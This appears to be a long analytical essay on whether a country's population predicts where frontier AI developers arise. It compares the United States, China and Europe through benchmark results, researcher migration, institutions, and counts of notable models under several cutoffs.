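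Some of this split may reflect which models the testers had tried, and AI models can improve a lot in a few months. K3, from a Chinese laboratory, is the best evidence that the split was temporary. On the long, private projects of AA-Briefcase, the kind of work where Chinese models had looked weakest, K3 met 51% of the graders' requirements. Fable 5 met 56%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model, met 42%. K3 took two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

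The October results make it harder to believe that the split has disappeared, because the gap widened when Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests. K3 placed third in July on the older, easier set. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but still weaker at using tools and at demanding reasoning.

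## The argument that a large population does not produce frontier AI firms

China has about 1.4 billion people, and its best models still trail those of a country with about 340 million. It is tempting to conclude that a country's size has little to do with whether it produces frontier AI firms. The argument needs only public counts:

1. If large populations produced frontier AI firms, the countries with the most people would have the most firms at the very top.
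2. China has about four times as many people as the United States, and the European Union has over 100 million more than the United States.
3. Most of the firms at the very top are American.
4. So population does not predict where frontier AI firms appear.

The third premise is true if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are counted, but a lower cutoff adds up to nine Chinese developers. Even if the premise is true, three cases are very few to draw a rule from. The first premise is also too strong, because population could matter a lot without deciding the ranking by itself, just as height helps in basketball even though the world's best player is rarely the tallest.

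India supports the argument, since it has more people than China but none of the sixteen developers that usually come up in debates about the frontier. Two small countries, Switzerland and Singapore, count against it. Each has about 110 leading AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but neither has any of the sixteen developers. Nearly all of the sixteen are in China and the United States, the second and third most populous countries. A large population is not enough to produce frontier firms, but it may still help a great deal.

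### Why more people should mean more ideas

Economists have a well-known reason to expect larger populations to be more inventive. People come up with ideas, and once an idea exists, everyone can use it. In a 1993 paper, Michael Kremer assumed that each person has about the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves faster where there are more people. He checked this by comparing the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and the connected landmass of Eurasia and Africa, which rising seas had cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. By 1500 AD, the regions with more people had more advanced technology.

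Charles Jones's model, from 1995, counts researchers instead of everybody:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and φ describes whether old ideas make new ones easier or harder to find.

The economist Alex Tabarrok applied this kind of reasoning to China in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Mathematics of Chinese Innovation*, writing that "more people means more ideas." China employs about 2.6 million full-time researchers in all fields and the United States about 1.7 million, although the United States has far more per million people (4,500 compared with 1,700).

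China has four times the population of the United States but only about one and a half times as many researchers. If both countries can use the same stock of ideas, Jones's formula gives China 53% more new ideas when λ is 1 and 24% more when λ is 0.5. Differences in funding or equipment could outweigh an advantage of that size.

The growth models also don't predict which country will lead. Kremer's test worked because Tasmanians could not learn from Eurasians, but AI researchers read each other's papers within days, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Tabarrok himself stressed that ideas cross borders and that an American would benefit almost as much from a Chinese cure for cancer as from an American one. If so, a larger China should speed up AI research everywhere. Someone could therefore accept Kremer's and Jones's work and still think that population is a poor guide to where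 frontier firms will be.

### From trained researchers to the exceptional few

To produce a frontier AI firm, a country with a large population must also train researchers, a few of them must be exceptional, those few must choose to work in that country, and someone must give them money and the freedom to use it.

China does very well at the first step. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The article, a Chinese summary of a Washington Post piece, also gives figures from the research company Digital Science of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Both ratios are close to the ratio of the two populations.

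However, counts of AI researchers are not very reliable. Digital Science's figure for China was 30,000 in July 2025, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025). The 70% rise in sixteen months probably reflects newer data or a changed definition as well as hiring. Stanford HAI, using data from a different company, counts over 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, about sixteen times Digital Science's figure for the country. China's researchers are also younger. According to The Economist's analysis of Digital Science's data, 47% of them were students, compared with about 30% in the West.

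The quality of AI education also varies. China added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programs between 2018 and early 2024. Damien Ma, who studies AI talent, said in WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* that many of these programs taught industrial and manufacturing uses of AI rather than the generative AI behind chatbots.

But frontier research may depend very little on the average researcher. Ten ordinary papers do not add up to one great one, and a company needs to find a better training method only once to use it in every later model. For example, He Kaiming and a few colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing developed ResNet, a method for training very deep neural networks. Nearly all generative AI models use its central idea, and 凤凰网 reports that, by the journal Nature's count, the ResNet paper is the most cited of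 this century.

Founders come from a small group as well. According to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), faculty and alumni of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded all four of China's top generative AI startups: Zhipu (now Z.ai), Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax. The list omits DeepSeek, which became more famous than any of them five months later. Even so, founding those four is a remarkable record for one university in a country of 1.4 billion people.

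If only the best researchers matter, the argument against population is weaker, because China's low number of researchers per head is no great handicap and its size should give it more exceptional people. Tabarrok estimates that one worker in a thousand has an IQ of about 145 or more, or about 170,000 people in the American labor force and 770,000 in the Chinese one. He assumes that ability has the same distribution in both countries, and he counts everyone who could have become a researcher, including many who never got the schooling.

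Suppose a frontier company needs 500 people with a talent that one worker in 100,000 has. (The Economist's analysis found 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including designers and marketing staff.) By Tabarrok's method, the United States has 1,700 such people, enough for three companies, and China has 7,700, enough for fifteen. On these assumptions, China should have many more frontier companies than the United States.

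China's larger population does not imply that it should have the best AI firm. If ability follows a bell curve, the cutoff for the top 500 people in the Chinese labor force would be about 0.3 standard deviations, or about five IQ points, higher than the cutoff for the top 500 in the American labor force. IQ is a crude measure of research ability, but the same would be true of any talent with a bell-shaped distribution. A much larger population has many more exceptional people, but its best are only slightly better than the best of a smaller country. An advantage that small could easily vanish if the smaller country has better equipment or recruits some of the larger country's best people.

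### Where the best researchers work

Migration affects the smaller country much more than the larger one. In the example, if a quarter of the exceptional Chinese workers moved to the United States, the American group would more than double, from 1,700 to about 3,600, while China would still have about 5,800.

The figures come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study that Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced the careers of over 10,000 people who had papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and compared them with authors from 2022. They defined a person's country of origin as the country where that person earned their first degree.

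| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

Only 13% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of those still work there. They make up about 12% of all the authors, or about a third of the 34% who work in the United States. The other two thirds took their first degree abroad. In China, nearly all the authors who work there also took their first degree there. They make up about 39% of all the authors, while 41% work in China.

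The population argument compares 340 million Americans with 1.4 billion Chinese, but American companies recruit from the whole world, including China, which undermines the argument's second premise. Simon (2026) calls this recruitment the "capture effect". 凤凰网 mentions a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. In The Economist's analysis, 15% of GPT-5's contributors had a degree from a Chinese institution. He Kaiming now teaches at MIT and works for Google DeepMind.

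NeurIPS authors are an imperfect sample of the people who build frontier models. The 2025 meeting had over 25,000 of them, which is a large group to call "elite". *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that the career histories came from profiles the researchers had filled in themselves, and the study covers only about 40% of the authors. The ranking of workplaces is a bigger reason for doubt. Google fell from first place in 2022 to below Peking University and Tsinghua in 2025, although it had hardly become worse at AI.

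A likelier explanation is that companies publish less of their best work. Stanford HAI found that industry produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 but six of the top 100 of 2024, although companies now make over 90% of notable models. The Carnegie figures are therefore good evidence of where China's trained researchers live, but weaker evidence of who works on the strongest models.

### The fall in migration to the United States

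The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

The ten people lost out of 100 included Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot in 2023. His company now makes the best open-weight model in the world. Another returnee founded a startup, and two took senior positions at Chinese technology giants. If frontier work depends on a few exceptional people, a retention rate of 87% is less informative than it seems, because it counts every researcher equally.

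The larger change is that fewer of the leading Chinese-trained researchers now come to the United States at all. In 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, 56% of leading researchers with Chinese first degrees were studying or working at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2025, the Carnegie study found that 69% of the Chinese-trained group were working in China. Ma and Yang suggest this is because China's AI industry has more jobs and American visa rules have become stricter, especially for Chinese graduate students in science. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution which found that China now produces frontier-model researchers who have never trained or worked abroad.

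Scientists in other fields have been going back too. The number returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and over half of the returnees came from the United States, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). (SCCEI is the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.)

Stanford HAI reports a much steeper fall in migration from elsewhere, with arrivals of AI researchers and developers down 89% since 2017 and 80% in the last year. Net arrivals averaged 324.6 a month in 2022 and 26.0 a month in 2025. The dataset covers talent outside China, so it can't show whether Chinese researchers have stopped coming. Stanford HAI also states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the dataset can't support that comparison with China.

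American policy seems likely to reduce the flow further. Stan reports that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, and that Chinese AI and chip firms are giving their engineers shares to keep them. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the trend of the last ten years continues, China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028.

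China still struggles to recruit foreign researchers, even though it has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). In the Carnegie study, 30 Chinese-trained researchers worked in the United States in 2025 for every American-trained researcher who worked in China, down from 46 in 2022. The United States still had a net gain of about 2,100 researchers, while China had a net loss of about 1,700. China overtook the United States by keeping more of its own researchers, and it can keep raising the share it retains for some time because almost a third still leave.

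The effect on frontier firms could take years to appear. Most people who choose Beijing over Boston for a doctorate in 2026 will not lead research teams before the 2030s, and American companies still rely on researchers they attracted when moving to the United States was easier.

### Whether China's institutions hold it back

If China has plenty of trained researchers and increasingly keeps them, the reason it does not have the leading firm must lie mostly in the last step, from researchers to firms. Money is part of the reason. By CFR's figures, private investors put about $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, though CFR warns against taking this comparison too literally. Some economists think the deeper cause is China's political system.

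Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, point out that the Communist Party controls the courts, banks, universities and media, and even gives orders to private firms. Such a state can put enormous resources behind a chosen goal, so it can produce a DeepSeek, just as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik. But an industrial revolution needs a long series of inventions that build on each other. They argue that this requires independent courts, secure property rights, investors willing to take risks and open debate. It also requires customers with money to spend, and China has weak demand and falling prices.

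Guo and Xu cite the talent figures as evidence: many of the best AI researchers are Chinese, but they say major international AI awards have extremely rarely, if ever, gone to someone whose breakthrough came at a Chinese institution. ResNet complicates both sides' arguments because Chinese researchers developed it in Beijing while working for an American company. This suggests that China's schools and the Beijing location were no obstacle, and that the employer may have mattered.

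Their historical claim that "no industrial revolution has ever emerged outside advanced democratic capitalism" is hard to accept as it stands. Very few people in Britain could vote when its cotton mills opened. Imperial Germany, where the Kaiser and not parliament chose the government, led the world in chemicals before the First World War. Both countries had courts that protected property, so these examples weaken the claim about democracy much more than the claim about property and contracts.

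Europe is also a problem for the theory. The European Union has independent courts, free speech and rich customers, but only one of the sixteen developers, while China has nine. Good institutions may help AI firms, but they are not enough by themselves, and bad ones have not kept Chinese companies from getting close to the frontier. Guo and Xu could fairly answer that they were writing about a whole industrial revolution, which is much larger than a few strong models. But then their argument does not directly explain why Moonshot is behind Anthropic.

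The most common reply is that similar predictions about China have been wrong before. Ten or twenty years ago, many people thought that a country without democracy could not keep growing, and China kept growing. But most of that growth came from adopting existing technology, which *China-AI forecasts* distinguishes from inventing new technology, so the skeptics' mistake about growth does not show that they are wrong about invention.

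Clean energy is a better counterexample. Tabarrok cites reporting that China now leads the world in solar power, batteries and hydrogen, as measured by high-quality patents and scientific citations. China has innovated at the frontier in these fields under the same courts and ruling party that its AI firms operate under.

There is also some evidence that China's state institutions help. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), the government made AI a national priority in 2017, and local plans, state-backed funds and lenient rules for startups followed. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* summarizes a study by Hanming Fang and colleagues that tested critics' suspicion that such programs produce many worthless patents. The study measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both China and the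 United States, including those held by Chinese state-owned companies. Private Chinese firms were also slightly more likely to cite patents from state-owned companies and universities than those from other private firms.

The same study also contains evidence for the other side. China granted nearly four times as many AI patents as the United States in 2023 (183,302 compared with 48,197), but Chinese inventors cited American AI patents much more intensively than Americans cited Chinese ones. This suggests that, despite its many inventions, China still learns more from the United States than the United States learns from China.

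Regulation probably explains little of the gap. Analysts at Recorded Future, a security company, expect Chinese rules to delay products for the public but not frontier research.

### Breakthroughs or steady scaling

How much this matters depends on what kind of work AI progress requires. One participant in an online forum argued that AI suits China almost perfectly, because China has money and data, builds big projects quickly, and works well toward measurable targets. China's supposed weakness is a lack of revolutionary thinking, but the participant argued that AI needs such thinking less than most sciences do, because so much of its progress comes from scaling up known methods.

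Another participant doubted the weakness was real, but thought the important question was whether leadership in AI depends on breakthroughs or on small improvements and scaling. If breakthroughs spread quickly, the country that is better at improving and scaling them should win, even if it never makes one. The first participant added that the cause of the weakness matters for forecasting. A country can fix bad funding rules in a few years, so an institutional weakness could end suddenly, while a cultural one would fade slowly.

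Breakthroughs have spread quickly so far. For example, DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with R1 in about four months. Yet China is not ahead, as it should be by the forum's logic. The most likely reason is that the first participant was wrong about which country would be better at scaling. American companies have had far more money and computing power for scaling up known methods, and a larger population does not make up for that.

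## How many frontier developers each country has, and which ones the counts leave out

The population argument depends on the claim that most frontier AI firms are American. The usual evidence is a yearly count of "notable" models, which for 2025 lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 2 from Europe. But the same data include more Chinese companies than American ones, and a notable model can be far behind the frontier.

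### What makes a model notable

The count starts with Epoch AI's database of AI models. Epoch AI has marked 1,128 of the 3,731 entries as notable, or 30%. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model needs only one of the following:

- over 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
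- over a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognized benchmark
- historical significance
- a decision by Epoch's staff that it is at least as notable as models that meet the other criteria

(Another page from Epoch AI still gives 1,000 citations as the threshold. This should matter little for counts of recent models, which have had no time to collect either number.)

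A model can meet the performance criterion on a specialized task. Epoch's own example is GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. A company could therefore make notable models for years without making one that competes with Claude or GPT.

The cost criterion gets harder to meet as the leaders spend more. By Luong's figures, Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025, used 3% as much training compute as Grok 4. If cost is proportional to compute, its cost was three times the 1% threshold, and a model with a quarter of its compute would have had to qualify in some other way. The criterion therefore disadvantages developers who train cheaply, many of whom are Chinese.

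The AI Index sorts Epoch's list by country. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts a model for every country where at least one author's institution is based, so one model can count for more than one country. For 2025, this gives South Korea five models, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each.

China almost certainly did not double its output of notable models in 2025, although comparing different editions of the AI Index suggests that it did. Earlier editions reported 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 American, 15 Chinese and 3 European models for 2024. The new edition reports 50, 30 and 2 for 2025, but Stanford HAI also reports that releases fell in every major region that year. If so, the 2024 totals must have grown by the time of the new edition, from 15 to at least 31 for China and from 40 to at least 51 for the United States.

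These totals grow because Epoch keeps adding older models. It usually adds the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The count for the latest year is likely to be too low, perhaps especially for China, which has many developers that are little known in the West. Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, with no explanation of the difference, though the ratio is about 1.7 to 1 either way.

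### More American models, more Chinese companies

The AI Index also shows the twenty organizations with the most notable models in 2025. Fifteen of them are companies.

| Company | Country | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 19 |
| Google | United States | 12 |
| Alibaba | China | 11 |
| Anthropic | United States | 7 |
| xAI | United States | 5 |
| DeepSeek | China | 4 |
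| LG | South Korea | 4 |
| ByteDance | China | 3 |
| Meta | United States | 3 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 3 |
| Z.ai | China | 3 |
| MiniMax | China | 2 |
| Nvidia | United States | 2 |
| Ant Group | China | 1 |
| Baidu | China | 1 |

The six American companies have 48 notable models, an average of eight each, while the eight Chinese companies have 28, an average of three and a half. OpenAI alone has more than the seven Chinese companies other than Alibaba combined.

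The number of models a company releases is poor evidence of how good its best model is. Alibaba had more notable models than Anthropic in 2025 but is not generally considered to have been ahead. OpenAI's 19 notable models are probably not small variants of the same few, since Epoch usually keeps only the version of a model that used the most compute. But a company that releases a model every month will still have a higher count than one that releases a better model twice a year.

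The chart lists only twenty organizations, so it could easily leave out companies that had one notable model. It doesn't include Amazon, Tencent, Xiaomi or Mistral.

Google raises a different problem because it develops models in more than one country. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, and Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* puts the number of people behind Gemini 2.5 at over 3,000. Some of them surely work in Britain. Under the AI Index's own rule, most of Google's twelve models should then count as British as well as American, which would put the United Kingdom third in the world, well ahead of South Korea. But the index credits the United Kingdom with only one model. Epoch AI's data also lists only the United States as the country for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Treating Google as American seems reasonable, since its owner is American, but it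 isn't the rule that Stanford HAI describes.

### Counting by computing power

Epoch has another count, of models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* presents it by country. This avoids arguments about what is notable, but the threshold is very low for 2026. Using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches it after 2.4 trillion tokens:

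6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 10^23

Training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as the count's threshold. Training a model at the threshold costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which thousands of companies could afford. The count is also cumulative, so a country would keep its total even if all its developers had quit in 2023. Epoch's staff searched Chinese sources in particular, but Our World in Data warns that they may have missed proprietary and secret models.

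Epoch AI's *Overview* defines a frontier model much more strictly, as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. This is useful for studying how fast the largest training runs are growing, but it can't settle whether China is at the frontier. A Chinese model that matched the best American one with a thirtieth of the compute would probably not qualify, even though that would be an impressive result.

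### How a cutoff can change the answer in four days

Counting developers by how well their models perform is better in principle, but it still requires choosing a cutoff. Within four days in October 2026, one Chinese model went from clearly inside a reasonable cutoff to clearly outside it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI's and Google's best models on that index at the time, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both scored 53. If a frontier developer is one whose best model scores within five points of the leader, Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google all qualified.

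On Tuesday, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but Gemini 4 Argon fell to 50 and Kimi K3.1 Pro to 46. Under the same five-point rule, only Anthropic and OpenAI still qualified.

The harder tests are probably the better guide, because narrow gaps on easy questions are misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on research-level physics problems and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%. On a test of scientific work with a computer, they scored 63% and 34%. But a count of frontier developers published that weekend would have been wrong about half of its companies by Tuesday.

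The count also depends on when companies release their models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), says that before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, several top-ten lists had become almost "an internal roll-call" of American models. American companies had released one flagship after another since September, while Chinese companies had released only light "Flash" models since late July. A top-ten list from early October would have suggested that China had almost no frontier developers, and one from July would have suggested the opposite.

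### A list from 2025, one year later

In 2025, a participant in an online forum tried to list the developers at the AI frontier. The list included four American companies (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic) and two Chinese ones (Moonshot and DeepSeek). It left out Meta, whose best model was Llama 4, because Meta had missed the move to reasoning models and Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, had overtaken it even in open-weight models. The participant was unsure about Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and someone who replied thought none of them belonged in the top tier.

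This was a sensible list in 2025, but about half of it needs revising a year later.

Leaving out Meta is the clearest mistake. It returned with its Muse models, including Muse Glimmer, an open model that Fortune (2026) reported on in August. By late November, Muse Wonder was fourth in Arena's general ranking with 1,511 points, ahead of every model from Anthropic, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. Fourth place shows that Meta is still in contention, though not that it is better than Anthropic, because Arena measures which answers people like.

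Alibaba belongs on the list too. Its Qwen4-Max entered Arena's front-end coding ranking in ninth place, the highest of any Chinese model and eight places above Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was also the top Chinese model in the agent ranking, though only eighteenth overall.

The newest models from DeepSeek and Z.ai tied on the October Intelligence Index, so including DeepSeek but not Z.ai is hard to justify. No similar evidence supports including Baidu, so the doubts about it look right. xAI was an obvious choice in 2025 but now has the weakest case of the American companies on the list. It won none of the nine tests in October and had no model in the top ten of Arena's general or front-end rankings in November.

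The same participant had asked GPT-5 for an overview of six big Chinese AI companies. The overview covered Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, 01.AI and DeepSeek, but not Moonshot, which would have the best open-weight model in the world about a year later.

### How specialists rank the Chinese laboratories

Specialists' rankings of Chinese AI developers have changed just as quickly. In August 2025, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects ranked nineteen Chinese laboratories by the quality and quantity of their open releases. It placed DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team "at the frontier" and listed Moonshot and Zhipu as "close competitors". In July 2026, Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap* revised the ranking, placing Moonshot and Zhipu at the frontier and DeepSeek and Qwen close behind.

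The same four companies were at the top of that ranking both times, so it has changed less than it might seem. Their consistency is better evidence of a stable group of strong Chinese developers than any single month's scores. The ranking below those four is much less certain. Lambert and Brand disagreed about whether MiniMax was still trying to reach the frontier. They described the models from Meituan, a food delivery company, as very strong but not widely used by developers, and said much the same of Ant Group's. Neither Meituan nor Ant is among the sixteen developers that people usually mention.

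Lambert wrote in November 2025 that some companies like Z.ai, Meituan and Ant might join DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi as household names in 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Of the first three, only Z.ai clearly has.

The 2025 ranking put ByteDance and Baidu near the bottom because Interconnects was ranking contributions to open AI and said it was not ranking raw ability. ByteDance kept its main models closed, but seven months after the ranking it had the top Chinese model on Arena. Anyone who used the ranking as a list of China's best AI companies would have left out one of the strongest.

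Rankings of open models also overstate the position of China as a whole, because most of the best American models are closed. Lambert and Brand had no American company in their top group in July 2026, which would be plainly wrong for AI in general. They guessed that one would join by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection, but Amazon joined instead, on 1 December.

### Why closed Chinese models go missing

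To test a closed model, researchers need an account with its developer, and a Chinese company that mainly serves Chinese customers may have little reason to make it easy for foreigners to get one. So Western lists are likely to include open Chinese models but miss some closed ones. This could become a bigger problem as more Chinese companies close their models, the way Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

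A model can also be missing from a ranking because it is too new. When IT之家 listed Chinese models from Arena's general ranking in late November, Kimi K3 was the highest, in 22nd place, and Qwen4-Max was not on the list. Its absence probably doesn't mean it was worse than Kimi K3, because Arena adds a model only once it has enough votes, and Qwen4-Max was brand new.

ByteDance's absence from the November list is harder to interpret. Its best model had 1,464 points on Arena in March, and the lowest-scoring Chinese model listed in November had 1,482. ByteDance may not have improved enough since March, or it may not have submitted its newest model. Such a company can reappear quickly, as Tencent did. Lambert and Brand called Tencent a wild card in July, and by November its Hy4 ranked 26th on Arena for front-end coding and 21st for agents, where it was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

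### Three rules applied to December 2026

Counting the sixteen developers of December 2026 under three rules can show how much all this affects the comparison between countries. The first rule counts only the maker of the best model, the second counts every developer within six months of the best, and the third counts every developer with a notable model.

An American model leads every broad ranking, so if only the developer of the top model counts as frontier, the United States has one frontier developer and every other country has none.

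The six-month rule takes more judgment to apply. A developer passes if its best model matches what the leading public model could do six months earlier. Raschka calculated the lag for two of the sixteen developers. On 3 December, Moonshot was 93 days behind and Amazon was 177, so both pass. Anthropic passes because it is the leader, and OpenAI and Google pass because both have been at or near the top of the Intelligence Index since late October.

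Meta and Alibaba are less clearly frontier developers. Amazon's Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, so Fable 5 is roughly the standard for comparison. Meta's Muse Wonder scores slightly higher than Fable 5 in Arena's general ranking, 1,511 to 1,504. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is about level with GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September, at front-end coding. Each of these results comes from a single kind of test, but together with the companies' other results, they are probably enough to count both companies as frontier developers.

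That makes five American developers and two Chinese ones. Arguably xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai also belong, which would make it six American and four Chinese. There is no good evidence that Mistral is within six months of the frontier.

Using only Arena's general ranking would give a worse result for China. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model there, had 1,488 points in November, while Claude Opus 4.6, which was already the top American model in March, had 1,503. By that standard, no Chinese developer is within six months. But OpenAI had no model in the top ten either, which would put its place at the frontier in doubt, so the standard is probably a bad one.

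Under the notable-model rule, all sixteen developers almost certainly pass, since a million monthly users is enough. The 2025 list adds four that people rarely mention in arguments about the frontier: Nvidia and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in the United States, Ant Group in China and LG in South Korea. (Universities are left aside here.)

The table gives the totals, with the number per 100 million people in brackets. The bracketed figures are based on populations of 340 million for the United States, 1.4 billion for China, 450 million for the European Union and 52 million for South Korea.

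| Rule | United States | China | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the best model | 1 (0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within six months of the best | 5 (1.5) | 2 (0.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Any notable model | 8 (2.4) | 10 (0.7) | 1 (0.2) | 1 (1.9) |

China has more developers than the United States under the notable-model rule and fewer under the other two. Per person, the United States has more under all three, by about ten to one for developers within six months and a little over three to one for developers with any notable model.

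The per-person figures can mislead too. To match the American rate under the six-month rule, China would need 21 developers that close to the frontier, three times as many as the two countries now have combined. Frontier models cost so much to train that the whole world may not be able to support 21. In a very small place, a single university can produce enough to make the rate high. Hong Kong's one notable model in 2025 gives it about 13 per 100 million people, close to the American figure of 15.

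### What this does to the population argument

Most of the top firms are American if a "top" firm must have the best model or one within six months of it, but not if any notable model is enough. Anyone who argues from this premise should say which definition they are using, and shouldn't use a count of notable models to support a claim about the very top.

The argument is still right that China has fewer developers than its population would suggest, whatever the cutoff. Dividing the seven developers within six months between the two countries by population would give China five or six, but it has two. Dividing the eighteen American and Chinese developers with notable models the same way would give China fourteen or fifteen, but it has ten.

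South Korea also gives the argument some limited support. It had five notable models in 2025, which is only a sixth of China's total but nearly 10 per 100 million people, compared with about 2 in China. So a country clearly doesn't need a large population to produce notable models. However, LG made four of the five, and no South Korean company is among the sixteen usually mentioned at the frontier.

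The part of the argument suggesting that China's size has got it nowhere doesn't hold, because under the six-month rule China is the only country besides the United States with any developers at all. The American majority is also smaller than the totals for notable models suggest. Amazon will fall outside six months on 9 December unless it releases something better than Ergo. If it falls outside, and DeepSeek and Z.ai then each release a flagship as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro is now, the count will be four to four.

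## Europe's few frontier developers

Europe has only one frontier developer, Mistral, which is well behind the leaders. Yet the European Union and Britain together have over 500 million people, and their companies are free to buy the most advanced American chips. Chinese companies have done much better despite export controls, so neither population nor access to chips decides where frontier developers appear.

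### Mistral's fall from third place

Three researchers who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and within a year it had one of the best models in the world. The scores below are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each rank is among all the models Epoch AI tracked when that model came out. Both come from Epoch AI's pages *Mistral Large*, *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)*, *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* and *Mistral Medium 3*.

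| Model | Released | Score | Rank at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 120 | 3rd of 43 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 126 | 4th of 68 |
| Mistral Large 2 (update) | November 2024 | 129 | 11th of 93 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 133 | 25th of 115 |

In an older set of scores from Epoch AI, Mistral's Medium 3 scored about 135 and OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored about 147. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 both scored 139, so Mistral was already behind China as well. The best score on the scale has since reached 173.

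Mistral's distance from the leader hardly grew as it fell in rank. Mistral Large tied with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and the original GPT-4 of March 2023 had scored slightly higher, so Mistral was nearly a year behind when it came third. Medium 3 tied with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat the June version, which puts it roughly seven to ten months behind. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but Mistral seems to have improved about as fast as the leaders and lost its place because many other companies overtook it.

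### Mistral Large 4

Mistral previewed its newest flagship, Large 4, on 6 October 2026. In late November it had 26 points on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. That was a big improvement on Mistral's Medium 3.5, which had 5. But Artificial Analysis reported that three American models had 60 points or more by 17 November, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46 in October. Even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, whose place at the frontier is doubtful, were ahead of Mistral with 32.

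The preview looked much closer to its Chinese rivals on the older, easier version of the index. It scored 38, one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it was the best model from outside the United States and China. On the harder version, the preview trails DeepSeek by six points, though the newer DeepSeek score is for an updated model.

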